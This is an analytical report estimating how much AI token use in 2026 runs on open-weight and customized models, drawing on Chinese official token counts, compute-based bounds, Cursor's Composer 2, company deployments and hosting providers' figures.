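Prompts are a better measure than users of the open-weight share of this segment. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement company Comscore, which put ChatGPT at 50% of US prompts across seven assistants in June 2026 and Gemini at 30%. Both are closed, so open-weight models could have had at most 20% of these prompts. The true figure must be lower because Claude, also closed, gained share over the same months. Comscore didn't disclose its panel size or a margin of error, but its combined estimate for ChatGPT and Gemini would have to be far too high for open-weight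 models to lead among American consumers.

Coding subscriptions are harder to classify. A programmer pays a flat monthly fee, and the coding tool sends requests directly to whichever company runs the model. Claude and GPT models presumably handle much of this work, but counting all of it as closed-model use would leave out Cursor's Composer 2, one of the best-documented cases of customized open-weight use.

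### Use inside China

Chinese government bodies publish a national total of tokens processed per day, which no Western government does on the same scale. Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026) gives the early figures from China's National Data Administration. Two research institutes under the industry ministry, CCID and CAICT, later produced very different figures for June 2026.

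| Date | Tokens per day | Body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | National Data Administration |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion | National Data Administration |
| June 2026 | over 175 trillion | CCID |
| June 2026 | about 500 trillion | CAICT |

The CCID figure comes from 吴 (2026), in *最新报告显示我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量*, and the CAICT figure from 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), a machine-written summary of the institute's October report. The higher figure has circulated much more widely. 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* took it from the state broadcaster CCTV in August, and 人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026) repeated it in September. 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) still presented it as the latest figure in mid-November. These reports probably all rely on the same calculation, so they don't independently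 confirm the figure.

CAICT's June figure is 2.9 times CCID's, and a definition that is wider by a constant factor can't fully explain the gap. CAICT might include tokens that companies use inside their own apps, for instance, or repeated input that a server has stored and doesn't need to process again. But if its count had always been 2.9 times as large, it would have recorded about 290 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025, against the National Data Administration's 100 trillion. CAICT described June as nearly four times December, which puts its own December figure at only a little over 125 trillion. Either use nearly quadrupled in six months, or the kinds of traffic that only CAICT counts grew far faster than the rest.

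The older official series points towards the lower figure. It rose by 40% between the end of 2025 and March. Another 40% rise would have brought it to 196 trillion by June, not far from CCID's 175 trillion. Reaching 500 trillion would have taken growth of more than 250% in those three months. That isn't impossible, because agents were spreading quickly.

#### A check from one province

Regional data offer a rough test. 钛媒体's *截至10月底江苏月度词元调用量超450万亿* reports that Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, was using more than 450 trillion tokens a month at the end of October 2026, or about 15 trillion a day. The province had 279 exaflops of computing power (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), about 75% of it (209 exaflops) for AI. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports that China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of June, up 177% in a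 year.

Jiangsu therefore had 7% to 10% of China's AI computing power, depending on whether national capacity kept growing at that rate until October. If it also processed 7% to 10% of the country's tokens, the national total was roughly 160 trillion to 220 trillion a day, less than half of what CAICT reported for four months earlier.

This is weak evidence against the higher figure. Jiangsu's data centres may do more training than average, and its statisticians may not count people there who use an app served from Beijing. Jiangsu's volume also grew by 30% in October, so comparisons between different months are unreliable. But the evidence is still a reason not to treat 500 trillion as settled just because many outlets have printed it.

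CAICT's figure works out to roughly 360,000 tokens per person per day, or 11 million a month, across China's population of about 1.4 billion. Xinhua's June article describes a Beijing resident who pays China Mobile about 60 yuan a month for a cloud phone with an AI agent and an allowance of 50 million tokens. If CAICT is right, average use across the whole population equals about a fifth of that allowance. Ordinary chat could not generate this much, though companies' automated systems conceivably could.

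#### Which way China moves the estimate

OpenRouter's top ten models average 21 trillion tokens a day, only 12% of CCID's total and 4% of CAICT's. Some of those tokens may also be counted in the Chinese totals, since foreign programmers call DeepSeek's servers too.

Neither total separates open-weight models from closed ones. The model families CAICT tested (DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi) all include open-weight releases, but Chinese developers also sell closed models. If open-weight models handle between 30% and 80% of Chinese use, the two totals would imply 1,600 trillion to 12,000 trillion open-weight tokens a month, or 2.5 to 19 times the volume of OpenRouter's top ten.

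Including China could raise or lower an estimate of the worldwide open-weight share, depending on the figure used for the rest of the world. If half of Chinese use runs on open-weight models, including it would raise an estimate based on Menlo's 19% for American companies and lower one based on OpenRouter's 70%.

This use would look much smaller if it were measured by spending instead of tokens. CAICT's average price for Chinese model services in 2026 is 13.46 yuan, up from 6.8 yuan in late 2025. Typical foreign models released in 2026 average about 117.8 yuan. If China and the rest of the world bought equal numbers of tokens at these prices, China would account for about 10% of the spending.

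### Private servers

Self-hosted use runs on open-weight models, except at the few organizations that build their own models or license closed ones to run on their own machines. Leaving it out therefore makes any estimate of the open-weight share too low.

Companies sometimes describe the models they run, and T-Tech's account of its retrained Qwen is far more precise than any estimate of the segment's total. But a company that publishes such an account is probably proud of the result, and the many small or abandoned deployments stay unknown.

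Most companies do leave a download record. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, quotes the analyst Zeus Kerravala, who thinks that most enterprises evaluate, modify and deploy open-weight models through Hugging Face. In China, downloads may be recorded on other hubs. The People's Daily article reports that AtomGit, a state-backed hub, had more than 80,000 models and 12 million registered users in August 2026. An industry ministry official quoted by Xinhua put worldwide downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, nearly nine times the 1.15 billion that Lambert and Brand counted on Hugging Face up to March. The ministry's figure probably includes other hubs and many more kinds of model.

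Official figures on AI in industry don't measure token use. Large language models and Chinese-made chips now have more than 1,000 applications in twenty industries such as steel and cars, according to 吴. Xinhua's August article reports that over 30% of China's larger manufacturers use AI, and one of its examples is a camera system that finds defects a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. A factory with such a system counts as using AI even if it never runs a language model, so the adoption rate can't be converted into tokens.

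Governments and armed forces have strong reasons to run models on networks with no outside connection. Once staff have copied the weights in, no gateway or hub will record the models' use. Contract announcements may name a supplier and a price, but the price of computers, software and support doesn't show how many tokens the agency will process. Agencies also buy closed models for secure government clouds, so counting their use might not raise the open-weight share.

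### Personal computers and phones

Programs such as llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers. Their installation counts measure interest, not use, because they include people who tried a model once, reinstallations and automated tests. Adding the counts together also counts anyone with two of the programs twice. Telemetry, the usage data that a program sends back to its maker, would be better evidence, but people who run models locally for privacy are the most likely to switch it off. The popularity of converted model files on Hugging Face suggests that a substantial number of people run models locally.

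Tokens per person matter more than the number of people. If ten million people each ask a model on their own computer twenty questions a day, at 1,000 tokens per question, they process 6 trillion tokens a month in total, about 1% of the volume of OpenRouter's top ten. If each instead runs an agent that processes 50 million tokens a month, as in the China Mobile allowance, the total is 500 trillion, close to the volume of the top ten. A local agent could reach 50 million because most of its tokens are input, and a computer processes input much faster than it generates output.

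Phone sales are even less certain evidence of open-weight use. They show how many phones could run a small model, but manufacturers build some models into the operating system. These run on the user's own device, but they aren't open-weight unless their developers also release the weights. Even constant use of a phone's AI features may therefore not be open-weight use.

### A limit from computing power

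Every token takes some arithmetic, so the number of chips limits the number of tokens. Let N be the number of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips), F the peak number of operations each can perform per second, u the fraction of that peak they achieve on average, and A the model's active parameters. Each token needs about 2A operations, and a 30-day month has 2.592 million seconds, so

tokens per month = 2,592,000 × N × F × u / 2A

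Nvidia's DGX H100 server has eight H100 accelerators, each of which Nvidia rates at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A model with 32 billion active parameters, such as Qwen3-32B, performs about 64 billion operations per token. At its full rated speed, the server could process about 124,000 tokens a second, or 320 billion a month. No server sustains that speed, so the next table gives more realistic rates for one server and for a hypothetical 100,000 privately held accelerators.

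| Utilisation (u) | One server, per month | 100,000 accelerators, per month | Compared with OpenRouter's top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 16 billion | 200 trillion | 0.3 times |
| 20% | 64 billion | 800 trillion | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 160 billion | 2,000 trillion | 3.2 times |

The same chips could therefore process anywhere from a third to more than three times the token volume of OpenRouter's top ten. Even a perfect record of hardware sales would leave this tenfold uncertainty, and a buyer might use the chips for training instead.

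Private servers probably belong near the bottom of the table. To generate one token, an accelerator has to read all the active weights from memory, which for this model means about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can generate about 52 tokens a second for a single user while using only 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. Serving many users at once is more efficient because each read of the weights produces a token for every user. A busy cloud host can always find more requests to combine, but a company's server may sit idle every night. If it runs at 50% utilization for ten hours on each of 22 working days and is otherwise idle, its monthly average is 15%.

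This is also why the speed a user sees is the wrong number for the formula. In CAICT's tests, Chinese models averaged 78 output tokens a second in August 2026. That appears to be the speed of one answer, but a server may generate hundreds at the same time.

T-Tech's deployment shows that heavy private use can need little hardware. At the earlier guess of 2,000 tokens per request, its 116 million monthly requests would total 232 billion tokens. Two DGX H100 servers could handle that load at 50% utilisation, or fifteen at 5%. Either purchase would be too small to identify in national sales figures.

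#### Testing the Chinese totals

*绿色算力发展研究报告* (文, 2026) and Xinhua both put China's computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops at the end of June. By the same arithmetic, China could process about 2,950 trillion tokens a day if every chip ran a model with 32 billion active parameters at full speed. CCID's figure of 175 trillion tokens a day would take 6% of that capacity, and CAICT's 500 trillion would take 17%.

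Both figures are feasible, so the bound can't settle the disagreement. It would rule out 3,000 trillion tokens a day unless the typical model were much smaller. Many of the most popular models do have fewer active parameters, which reduces the computation per token and raises the limit. Training lowers the limit because it occupies part of the capacity. CCID also reported that the amount of data used in inference had overtaken the amount used in training for the first time, but this doesn't show that inference takes up most of the computing power, because training needs about three times as many operations per token.

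Xinhua gives a utilisation rate of 71.4% for China's computing facilities, but this probably measures how much of the equipment is rented out or switched on. A rented accelerator would count as fully used even if it sat almost idle all night waiting for requests. The rate is therefore probably too high to use as u. Using it would give 2,100 trillion tokens a day, more than four times the higher official figure.

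Software also affects how much use the same hardware can serve. 第一财经 describes Mooncake, a serving system that processes users' input on one group of machines and generates the answers on another. It let the same hardware handle 75% more requests and raised throughput on long texts more than fivefold. An estimate of private use based on last year's throughput could therefore be about right for companies still running the same software but far too low for those that have updated it.

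### The direction of each bias

The table lists how the open-weight share changes when an analyst leaves a segment out, compared with a count that includes it.

| Segment | Open-weight share without it | Best indicator | Quality of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct API contracts for closed models | Too high | Google's quarterly token rate | Good for Google, outdated for OpenAI |
| First-party chat apps | Too high outside China | Monthly users, Comscore's prompt shares | Fair for market shares, poor for tokens |
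| AI in search and office software | Too high | Google's 2025 total minus its API traffic | Poor |
| Coding subscriptions | Probably too high | Descriptions of single products, such as Composer 2 | Poor, and some customized use looks closed |
| Use inside China | Too low against surveys, possibly too high against gateways | Official daily token totals | Totals differ almost threefold; open-weight fraction unknown |
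| Company servers | Too low | Individual accounts, such as T-Tech's | Good for single cases, poor for the total |
| Government and military systems | Unknown | Contract announcements | Very poor |
| Personal computers | Too low | Downloads of converted models | Poor; tokens per user unknown |
| Phones | Unknown | Sales of capable phones | Very poor |

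## How much open-weight use runs on modified models

Each segment of AI use needs its own value of m, the fraction of open-weight use that runs on customized models. Of the factors in the accounting identity, m is the least measured. Gateways log a model's name but not how it was trained, hubs count published derivatives but not how much they are used, and pollsters rarely ask about retraining. The direct evidence is one survey result and a few companies' descriptions of their own models.

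### Menlo's figure for post-training

According to 观察者网, Menlo's 2026 report found that 10% of AI developers do post-training, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of those who do it rely on outside partners. The article doesn't define "AI developer", which could mean all 400 decision-makers in the survey or only those whose companies build their own applications. The 10% figure might not come from the survey alone, because 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026) notes that Menlo combined the answers with other material.

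If the 10% is a share of all 400 respondents, about 40 of them do post-training, about 36 of those use a partner, and the margin of error on the 10% is about 3 points. The previous survey had 495 respondents, so the rise from 6% to 10% is a little more than chance would usually produce. If only half of each sample counted as developers, chance could plausibly explain the rise.

Payment records suggest that the 10% figure for post-training describes a narrower group than all companies that buy AI. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that 6.1% of the AI-buying businesses on the expense platform Ramp paid for a model-serving platform in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. If 10% of all such businesses did post-training and 91% of those paid a partner for it, Ramp's figure should be at least 9.1%, even before counting businesses that use these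 platforms to run unmodified models. The two figures could still be consistent if many of the partners are consultancies or large cloud companies that Ramp puts in another category.

Menlo's 10% may also include companies that fine-tune closed models, which don't belong in m. The 91% can't be used to calculate h, the self-hosted fraction of customized use, because a company can hire a partner to train a model and then run the model on its own servers.

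### From developers to tokens

Suppose 100 firms use AI and ten of them customize open-weight models. An ordinary firm uses 1 billion tokens a month, and a very large coding application uses 400 billion.

| Who customizes | All tokens | Tokens on customized models | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten ordinary firms, for everything they do | 100 billion | 10 billion | 10% |
| Ten ordinary firms, for a fifth of what they do | 100 billion | 2 billion | 2% |
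| Nine ordinary firms and the coding application, for everything | 499 billion | 409 billion | 82% |
| The same ten, but the coding application for only a quarter of its tokens | 499 billion | 109 billion | 22% |
| Ten ordinary firms, while the coding application uses closed models | 499 billion | 10 billion | 2% |

A survey that counted firms equally would report 10% every time. In general, if d is the share of developers who customize, r is their average token use divided by everyone else's, and f is the fraction of their tokens that runs on customized models, then

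customized share of all tokens = d·r·f / (d·r + 1 − d)

Dividing the result by the open-weight share of tokens gives m. The next table shows this calculation for American companies, using Menlo's 10% for d and 19% for the open-weight share. The values of r and f are guesses.

| r | f | Customized share of all tokens | m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| 3 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
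| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 66% |

None of these guesses is absurd. T-Tech's retrained Qwen handles half the requests on its platform, so an f of 50% is possible for a committed company. The 19% rules out some combinations, though, because customized open-weight tokens can't outnumber open-weight tokens. If the developers who customize used customized models for everything, they could use at most 2.1 times as much AI as the others. That limit assumes Menlo's respondents recognized their customized models as open-weight, but a respondent who buys Composer 2 from Cursor may well not recognize it as open-weight.

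AI use is uneven enough for r to matter. Cursor reports that the most active 10% of its users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. This figure is for individual programmers, but a company with many heavy users will use far more than one with none.

### How Cursor built Composer 2

To customize a model today, a company chooses a base model, prepares examples or a way to score answers, trains the model, tests it and deploys it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes each step in unusual detail.

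Cursor compared candidate base models on their coding knowledge, their ability to track a program's state, how well they predicted Cursor's own code (measured by perplexity), and how efficiently they would run. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active.

Before the main training run, Cursor used a smaller Qwen model to test whether extra training on code was worthwhile. It gave three copies different amounts of this training and then put all three through the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy predicted code after the extra training, the higher it scored after reinforcement learning.

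For the reinforcement learning, Cursor built practice environments that imitated real sessions in its product, with the same tools. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares them with one another. In simplified form, if attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the group)

If two of eight attempts succeed and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, the average is 0.25. The successes get an advantage of 0.75, which makes them more likely in future, and the failures get −0.25. Many companies also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Cursor doesn't, because the division magnifies trivial differences when all the attempts are equally correct.

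The rewards also covered style and speed. Cursor penalized the model for making to-do lists and leaving them unfinished, for example, and for using too many tokens and tool calls. The second penalty grows with effort x as

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

With k = 1 and q = 2, this simplifies to x/(1 + x). The first unit of effort then adds 0.5 to the penalty and the next eight add only 0.4 in total, so the model learns to answer easy requests quickly without giving up on hard ones.

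Cursor tested Composer 2 on tasks from its own engineers' work. The typical solution changed 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two common public tests, and the instructions were much shorter. Composer 2 scored 61.3, and the original Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0. The gains were smaller on public tests. On Terminal-Bench, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it rose from 65.1 to 73.7 in Cursor's software, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for the unmodified model in its own software. Much of the benefit therefore seems specific to Cursor's product, as Cursor intended.

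Cursor also prepared the model to run fast for customers. During continued pretraining, before reinforcement learning, it trained extra layers to predict several tokens ahead. The full model can then check those predictions together instead of generating each token separately.

#### How much of Composer is Cursor's

Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it announced Composer 2, and confirmed that the model was built on Kimi only after users found references to it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, which started from the same version of Kimi, *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share at 85%. If Cursor calculated both figures the same way, it used nearly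 twice as much computing power for its own training on Composer 2.5 as on Composer 2.

Fireworks ran Composer 2 during its reinforcement learning, when the model had to generate huge numbers of attempts. The main evidence that Fireworks also hosts Composer for customers is a statement from Moonshot, which Willison reproduces. Composer 2 therefore counts as hosted customized use, even though Cursor controls what the weights contain.

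#### How much people use it

Cursor's usage page gives no token count for Composer, and revenue is a poor substitute. According to *How Good is Cursor's Composer 2?* by offthegridxp, Cursor's annualized sales reached $2 billion in February 2026. Composer 2's standard price is $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, which averages $0.70 per million tokens if there are nine input tokens for each output token. If a tenth of Cursor's sales, $200 million a year, paid for Composer 2 at that average price, it would buy about 24 trillion tokens a month.

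That calculation ignores repeated input. Gergely's *The Pulse* summarizes Cursor data in which 90% of all tokens are earlier input that the server has stored and reads again. If Cursor charged nothing for those tokens, the same $200 million would buy about 270 trillion tokens a month. The estimates therefore range from 4% to 42% of the volume of OpenRouter's top ten models, and the range would be wider without the invented one-tenth figure. Individual subscribers also get a separate Composer allowance as part of a flat fee, so their payments don't vary with their token use.

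Composer's share of tokens within Cursor is probably higher than its share of costs. Gergely reports that a request to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost nearly ten times as much as one to Composer 2.5, though he points out that Cursor has an interest in making its own model look cheap.

The size of the coding market limits how far Cursor and its rivals can raise m. Menlo Ventures estimates 2026 spending on AI coding tools at $34 billion, of which $24 billion went to the AI labs' own coding agents. Those agents overwhelmingly run the labs' closed models. The other $10 billion went to independent companies such as Cursor, which are free to build on someone else's weights.

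Composer may soon stop counting as customized open-weight use. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is training new models from scratch on SpaceX hardware. SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor in April 2026 and has since bought it. If Cursor moves its users to one of the new models, a large amount of customized open-weight use will become closed-model use, perhaps without the users noticing.

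### Other companies' modified models

Cursor's competitor Cognition did the same. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model that the company made by training Kimi K3 further with reinforcement learning. The new model scores 4.5 to 5.8 points higher than the original on four benchmarks, although Moonshot had already given Kimi K3 extensive reinforcement learning for coding.

Two US House committees found further examples while investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists customization among the reasons for adopting these models and describes much of their use as hard to track. Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customized versions of Qwen on a US provider's servers. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges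 a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) calls only the second version fine-tuned, so it is unclear whether customizing the assistant changed its model's weights.

Airbnb's volume is small compared with that of coding agents. If each exchange or summary uses 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, its two systems process about 50 billion tokens a month. The lower estimate for Composer is almost 500 times as large. A few coding companies could therefore easily process more tokens than hundreds of companies like Airbnb, although those hundreds would make up most of the responses in a survey of companies.

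IANS reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. This count is a rare look at one company's whole collection, but it doesn't show how many of the 25 DoorDash had modified. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so their use of the models wouldn't appear in the developers' sales.

### Managed training services

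Menlo's 91% suggests that most companies that customize models don't run the whole process themselves. Fireworks AI, for example, lets customers train open-weight models and then serves the resulting models. Its *Own your specialized intelligence* displays the logos of Samsung, Uber, Notion, DoorDash, Cursor and other customers, but any of them may be running standard models without training their own.

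Together AI also offers hosting and fine-tuning. Tinker, a service from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, leaves more of the work to the customer, who writes the training procedure and supplies the data while Thinking Machines runs the GPUs. Tinker trains LoRA adapters rather than the full weights.

Adapters make it affordable to serve small customers. A host can keep one copy of a base model in memory and, for each request, add the small tables, B and A, that belong to the customer who sent it. A customer with a thousand requests a day then doesn't have to rent a whole server that would sit idle most of the time. Cursor updated all of Kimi's parameters, so Composer needs its own machines, but Cursor has enough traffic to keep them busy.

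These services would be the best place to measure hosted customized use. The companies that run them know which customer requests go to modified weights, so a few of them could remove much of the uncertainty by each publishing a single percentage.

### When customization is worthwhile

Switching to an open-weight model provides most of the cost saving that is the usual argument for customization, whether or not anyone modifies the model. At Menlo's average prices, a company that moves 50 billion tokens a month from closed to open-weight models saves about $28,500 a month. If an unmodified model is good enough, the company saves this without any training. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the software company DevRev, told Gillin that open-weight models were almost as accurate as the leading closed ones on DevRev's benchmark of business tasks. That suggests more open-weight use but a lower m.

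Customization saves more when it lets a small model replace a large one, as T-Tech's did with a model about seven times its size. This works best on a narrow task with plenty of examples, such as summarizing support calls in a fixed format. The company also needs enough traffic to recover the cost. If the project costs $200,000 and saves $10,000 a month more than the best unmodified model would, it takes 20 months to pay for itself, or two months with ten times the traffic.

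Private data is another reason to retrain an open model. A company that has recorded what its users asked, and which answers they accepted, has training material that no model developer can get. Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kulp that open models become an obvious option once a company has decent traffic and user data. He was talking about open models in general, but the same conditions favour retraining them. A company may also want independence from its suppliers. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that Cursor was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, which left it little control over its prices.

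The main argument against customization is that better base models keep arriving. The unmodified Kimi K3 scored 68.5% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, while SWE-1.7, Cognition's earlier customized model, scored 37.7%. Cognition could reuse its training methods and software on K3, but a company without them would have had to start again. A customized model that takes 20 months to pay for itself is a poor investment if a better free model arrives after six months.

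Replacing a model is also slow, which partly offsets this. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey in which 47% of respondents' companies had replaced the model in a working AI system within the past year. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and only 13% found it almost effortless. DoorDash estimated six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. If companies keep a model for a year or more because replacing it is so much work, a customized model has longer to earn back its cost. But replacing a model takes even more work if the company has also retrained it.

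Prompting has improved too. A model that follows long instructions well can often learn a house style or a set of rules from the prompt, which the company can edit in an afternoon. The large companies in a16z's survey had moved from fine-tuning towards prompting. Retraining needs people who can prepare data, notice when a model has learned to cheat the scoring, and repeat the tests after every update. Harman Kaur of the software company Tanium told Kulp that before any of this, a company has to decide which model to use, how to host it and where to start.

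These considerations suggest that a minority of companies customize models, and that they have heavy traffic and well-defined tasks. Their average use is probably higher than other developers', so r in the formula is probably greater than 1. f is harder to guess, because the same companies also have many small tasks for which retraining isn't worth the trouble.

### Fine-tuning a closed model

A company that has private training examples but doesn't want to handle model weights can fine-tune a closed model through its developer's API. This takes less skill than choosing and hosting an open-weight model, and the company can start from a more capable model. The developer can also inspect the training data.

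The customer gives up some control in return. It can use only the training methods that the developer offers, can't compress the model to fit cheaper hardware, and can't move it to another host if the price rises. Cursor could hardly have made Composer this way, because Cursor changed the reward, the training software and some of the model's layers.

OpenAI's withdrawal of self-serve fine-tuning removes the easiest way for many companies to fine-tune a closed model. Some will decide that prompting is good enough. Others will retrain an open-weight model instead, which raises m without increasing the number of companies that customize. If Menlo's 10% includes fine-tuning of closed models, its next survey could therefore show no growth in post-training even while customized open-weight use rises.

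## A combined estimate for late 2026

The estimate starts with American companies because Menlo's survey gives an open-weight share of their tokens (o). The table combines this share with illustrative values for m (the fraction of open-weight use that runs on modified models) and h (the fraction of that modified use that is self-hosted).

| Case | o | m | h | Modified (o·m) | Modified and self-hosted (o·m·h) |
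| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 15% | 5% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.15% |
| Central | 19% | 15% | 35% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| High | 31% | 40% | 60% | 12.4% | 7.4% |

The 19% is Menlo's September figure, and the 15% is that figure minus about the survey's simplest margin of error. The 31% is Databricks' share in November. The values of m and h are guesses, and figures from companies that host models suggest changing both.

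### Better values for m and h

Fireworks' *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR* reports that the company processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, over 95% of them from models "specialized on customers' proprietary data". That is about 1,140 trillion specialized tokens a month, or 39% of the 2,900 trillion open-weight tokens in Menlo's report. One host could therefore account for more than twice the total modified use implied by an m of 15%.

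The value of m may be lower than 39%, for three reasons. Fireworks doesn't define "specialized", so the term might include models that nobody has retrained, although Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) treats all specialized models as fine-tuned. Activant also uses an older volume of 25 trillion tokens a day, which would give 25%. And Menlo's total may leave out products such as Composer 2, whose buyers often don't know that the model is open-weight. If it left out all of Fireworks' specialized tokens, adding them to the denominator would give 28%.

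Including other hosts raises m. Constellation Research reports that Together AI handles more than 400 trillion tokens a month, an unknown share of them on modified models. According to Activant, the host Baseten runs billions of requests a week on fine-tuned models for OpenEvidence, a medical AI service. If we guess two billion requests a week and 2,000 tokens per request, OpenEvidence would add only about 17 trillion tokens a month.

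A central value of 30% for m seems reasonable, with a range of 15% to 60%. It implies 870 trillion modified tokens a month, well below what Fireworks says it serves on its own. It makes sense to discount Fireworks' figure somewhat because it comes from a fundraising announcement. Menlo Ventures invested in that round, so it has an interest in Fireworks as well as in Anthropic and OpenRouter.

If a few hosts serve this much modified use, self-hosting must account for less than 35% of it. For h, the self-hosted share, to be 20%, hosts would need to process about 700 trillion of the 870 trillion tokens. Fireworks alone could supply that amount with 61% of its specialized traffic.

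Surveys of where companies run AI don't give a better value for h. Akamai's *The State of AI Inference 2026* (2026) covers 200 people who influence AI deployment and reports that 46% run inference in a single cloud region, 22% in several regions and 19% on a mixture of cloud, company premises and machines near users. These percentages don't separate hosted from self-hosted use, because a company that runs a model in a cloud region may or may not control the GPUs. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 515 leaders at large American companies in late 2025 and found that 64% had begun deploying AI infrastructure on their own premises. This shows plenty of interest in private hardware but doesn't measure how much AI use runs on it.

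The value of o can stay at 19%. If open-weight and closed use kept growing after September at the past year's rates, o would be between 21% and 22% by December, a small change compared with the uncertainty in m and h.

| Input | Central value | 80% range | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o | 19% | 12–30% | Measured, by Menlo's survey |
| m | 30% | 15–60% | Inferred from Fireworks' and Menlo's token totals |
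| h | 20% | 8–50% | Assumed |

The 80% ranges are judgments, each meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value. The range for o allows for the possibilities that a few heavy users distort Menlo's sample and that companies in general are more like Databricks' customers.

The new central estimate for American companies is that 5.7% of tokens (0.19 × 0.30) run on modified open-weight models, and 1.1% (5.7% × 0.20) run on modified models that companies host themselves. The first figure is double the illustrative one, but the second has barely changed because the evidence that raises m also lowers h.

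### Adding the rest of the world

Menlo's figures imply that companies use about 15,300 trillion tokens a month. It isn't clear whether this total covers only American companies, so the calculation below treats it as all company use outside China and assumes that the American percentages apply to all of it. It also assumes that the total includes use on companies' private servers.

| Segment | Tokens a month (trillions) | o | m | h | Open-weight | Modified | Modified and self-hosted |
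| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies outside China | 15,300 | 19% | 30% | 20% | 2,907 | 872 | 174 |
| Chat apps, search and office software outside China | 5,000 | 3% | 5% | 20% | 150 | 8 | 2 |
| China | 6,000 | 50% | 10% | 30% | 3,000 | 300 | 90 |
| Personal devices | 100 | 100% | 15% | 100% | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 26,400 | | | | 6,157 | 1,195 | 281 |
| Share of total | 100% | | | | 23% | 4.5% | 1.1% |

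Each segment's weight, w, in the accounting identity is its share of total volume. The weights are 58% for companies, 19% for apps, 23% for China and 0.4% for personal devices.

The volume for apps is mostly an assumption. Google's products other than its API processed about 1,000 trillion tokens a month in October 2025. That traffic is now about 1,500 trillion a month if it has grown as fast as the number of Gemini app users, or about 4,600 trillion if it has grown as fast as Google's API traffic. Doubling these figures to allow for ChatGPT and other apps gives roughly 3,000 to 9,000 trillion, and 5,000 trillion is near the geometric mean of that range. The 3% open-weight share is also assumed, but it could be several times higher without adding much modified use, because open-weight developers normally run their standard releases in their own apps.

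China's volume estimate has more evidence to support it. The calculation uses 200 trillion tokens a day, slightly above the institute CCID's June figure of 175 trillion and in line with the estimate for October based on Jiangsu's data. 观察者网's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026) describes CCID's figure as the officially monitored core and the competing estimate of 500 trillion as a count with wider industrial coverage. All three of China's percentages are assumed. The 10% for m is based on a guess that much of China's traffic comes from large apps and standard APIs.

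The inputs for personal devices are all assumptions too. Ten million people each processing 10 million tokens a month would produce the 100 trillion in the table.

OpenRouter's traffic offers a rough check on the table's total. 宋 (2026), in *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%*, reports 252 trillion tokens for the week of November 23 to 29, equivalent to 1,080 trillion in thirty days, or 4% of the table's total. Activant estimated in August that OpenRouter carried 5% to 10% of the world's AI tokens, which would put the world total between 10,800 trillion and 21,600 trillion. The table's total may therefore be somewhat high, but both estimates are rough.

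Hardware doesn't rule out the self-hosted figure. About 140,000 H100 accelerators could process 281 trillion tokens a month at 5% utilization on a model with 32 billion active parameters. Activant reports that the developers of vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, each claim their software runs on around 400,000 GPUs in production. Commercial hosts run some of those GPUs, but the rest could easily include enough private machines to process that many tokens.

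### The same estimate in spending

At Menlo's average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed models, companies' tokens in the table would cost about $9.05 billion a month. Modified open-weight models would account for $113 million of that, or 1.3%.

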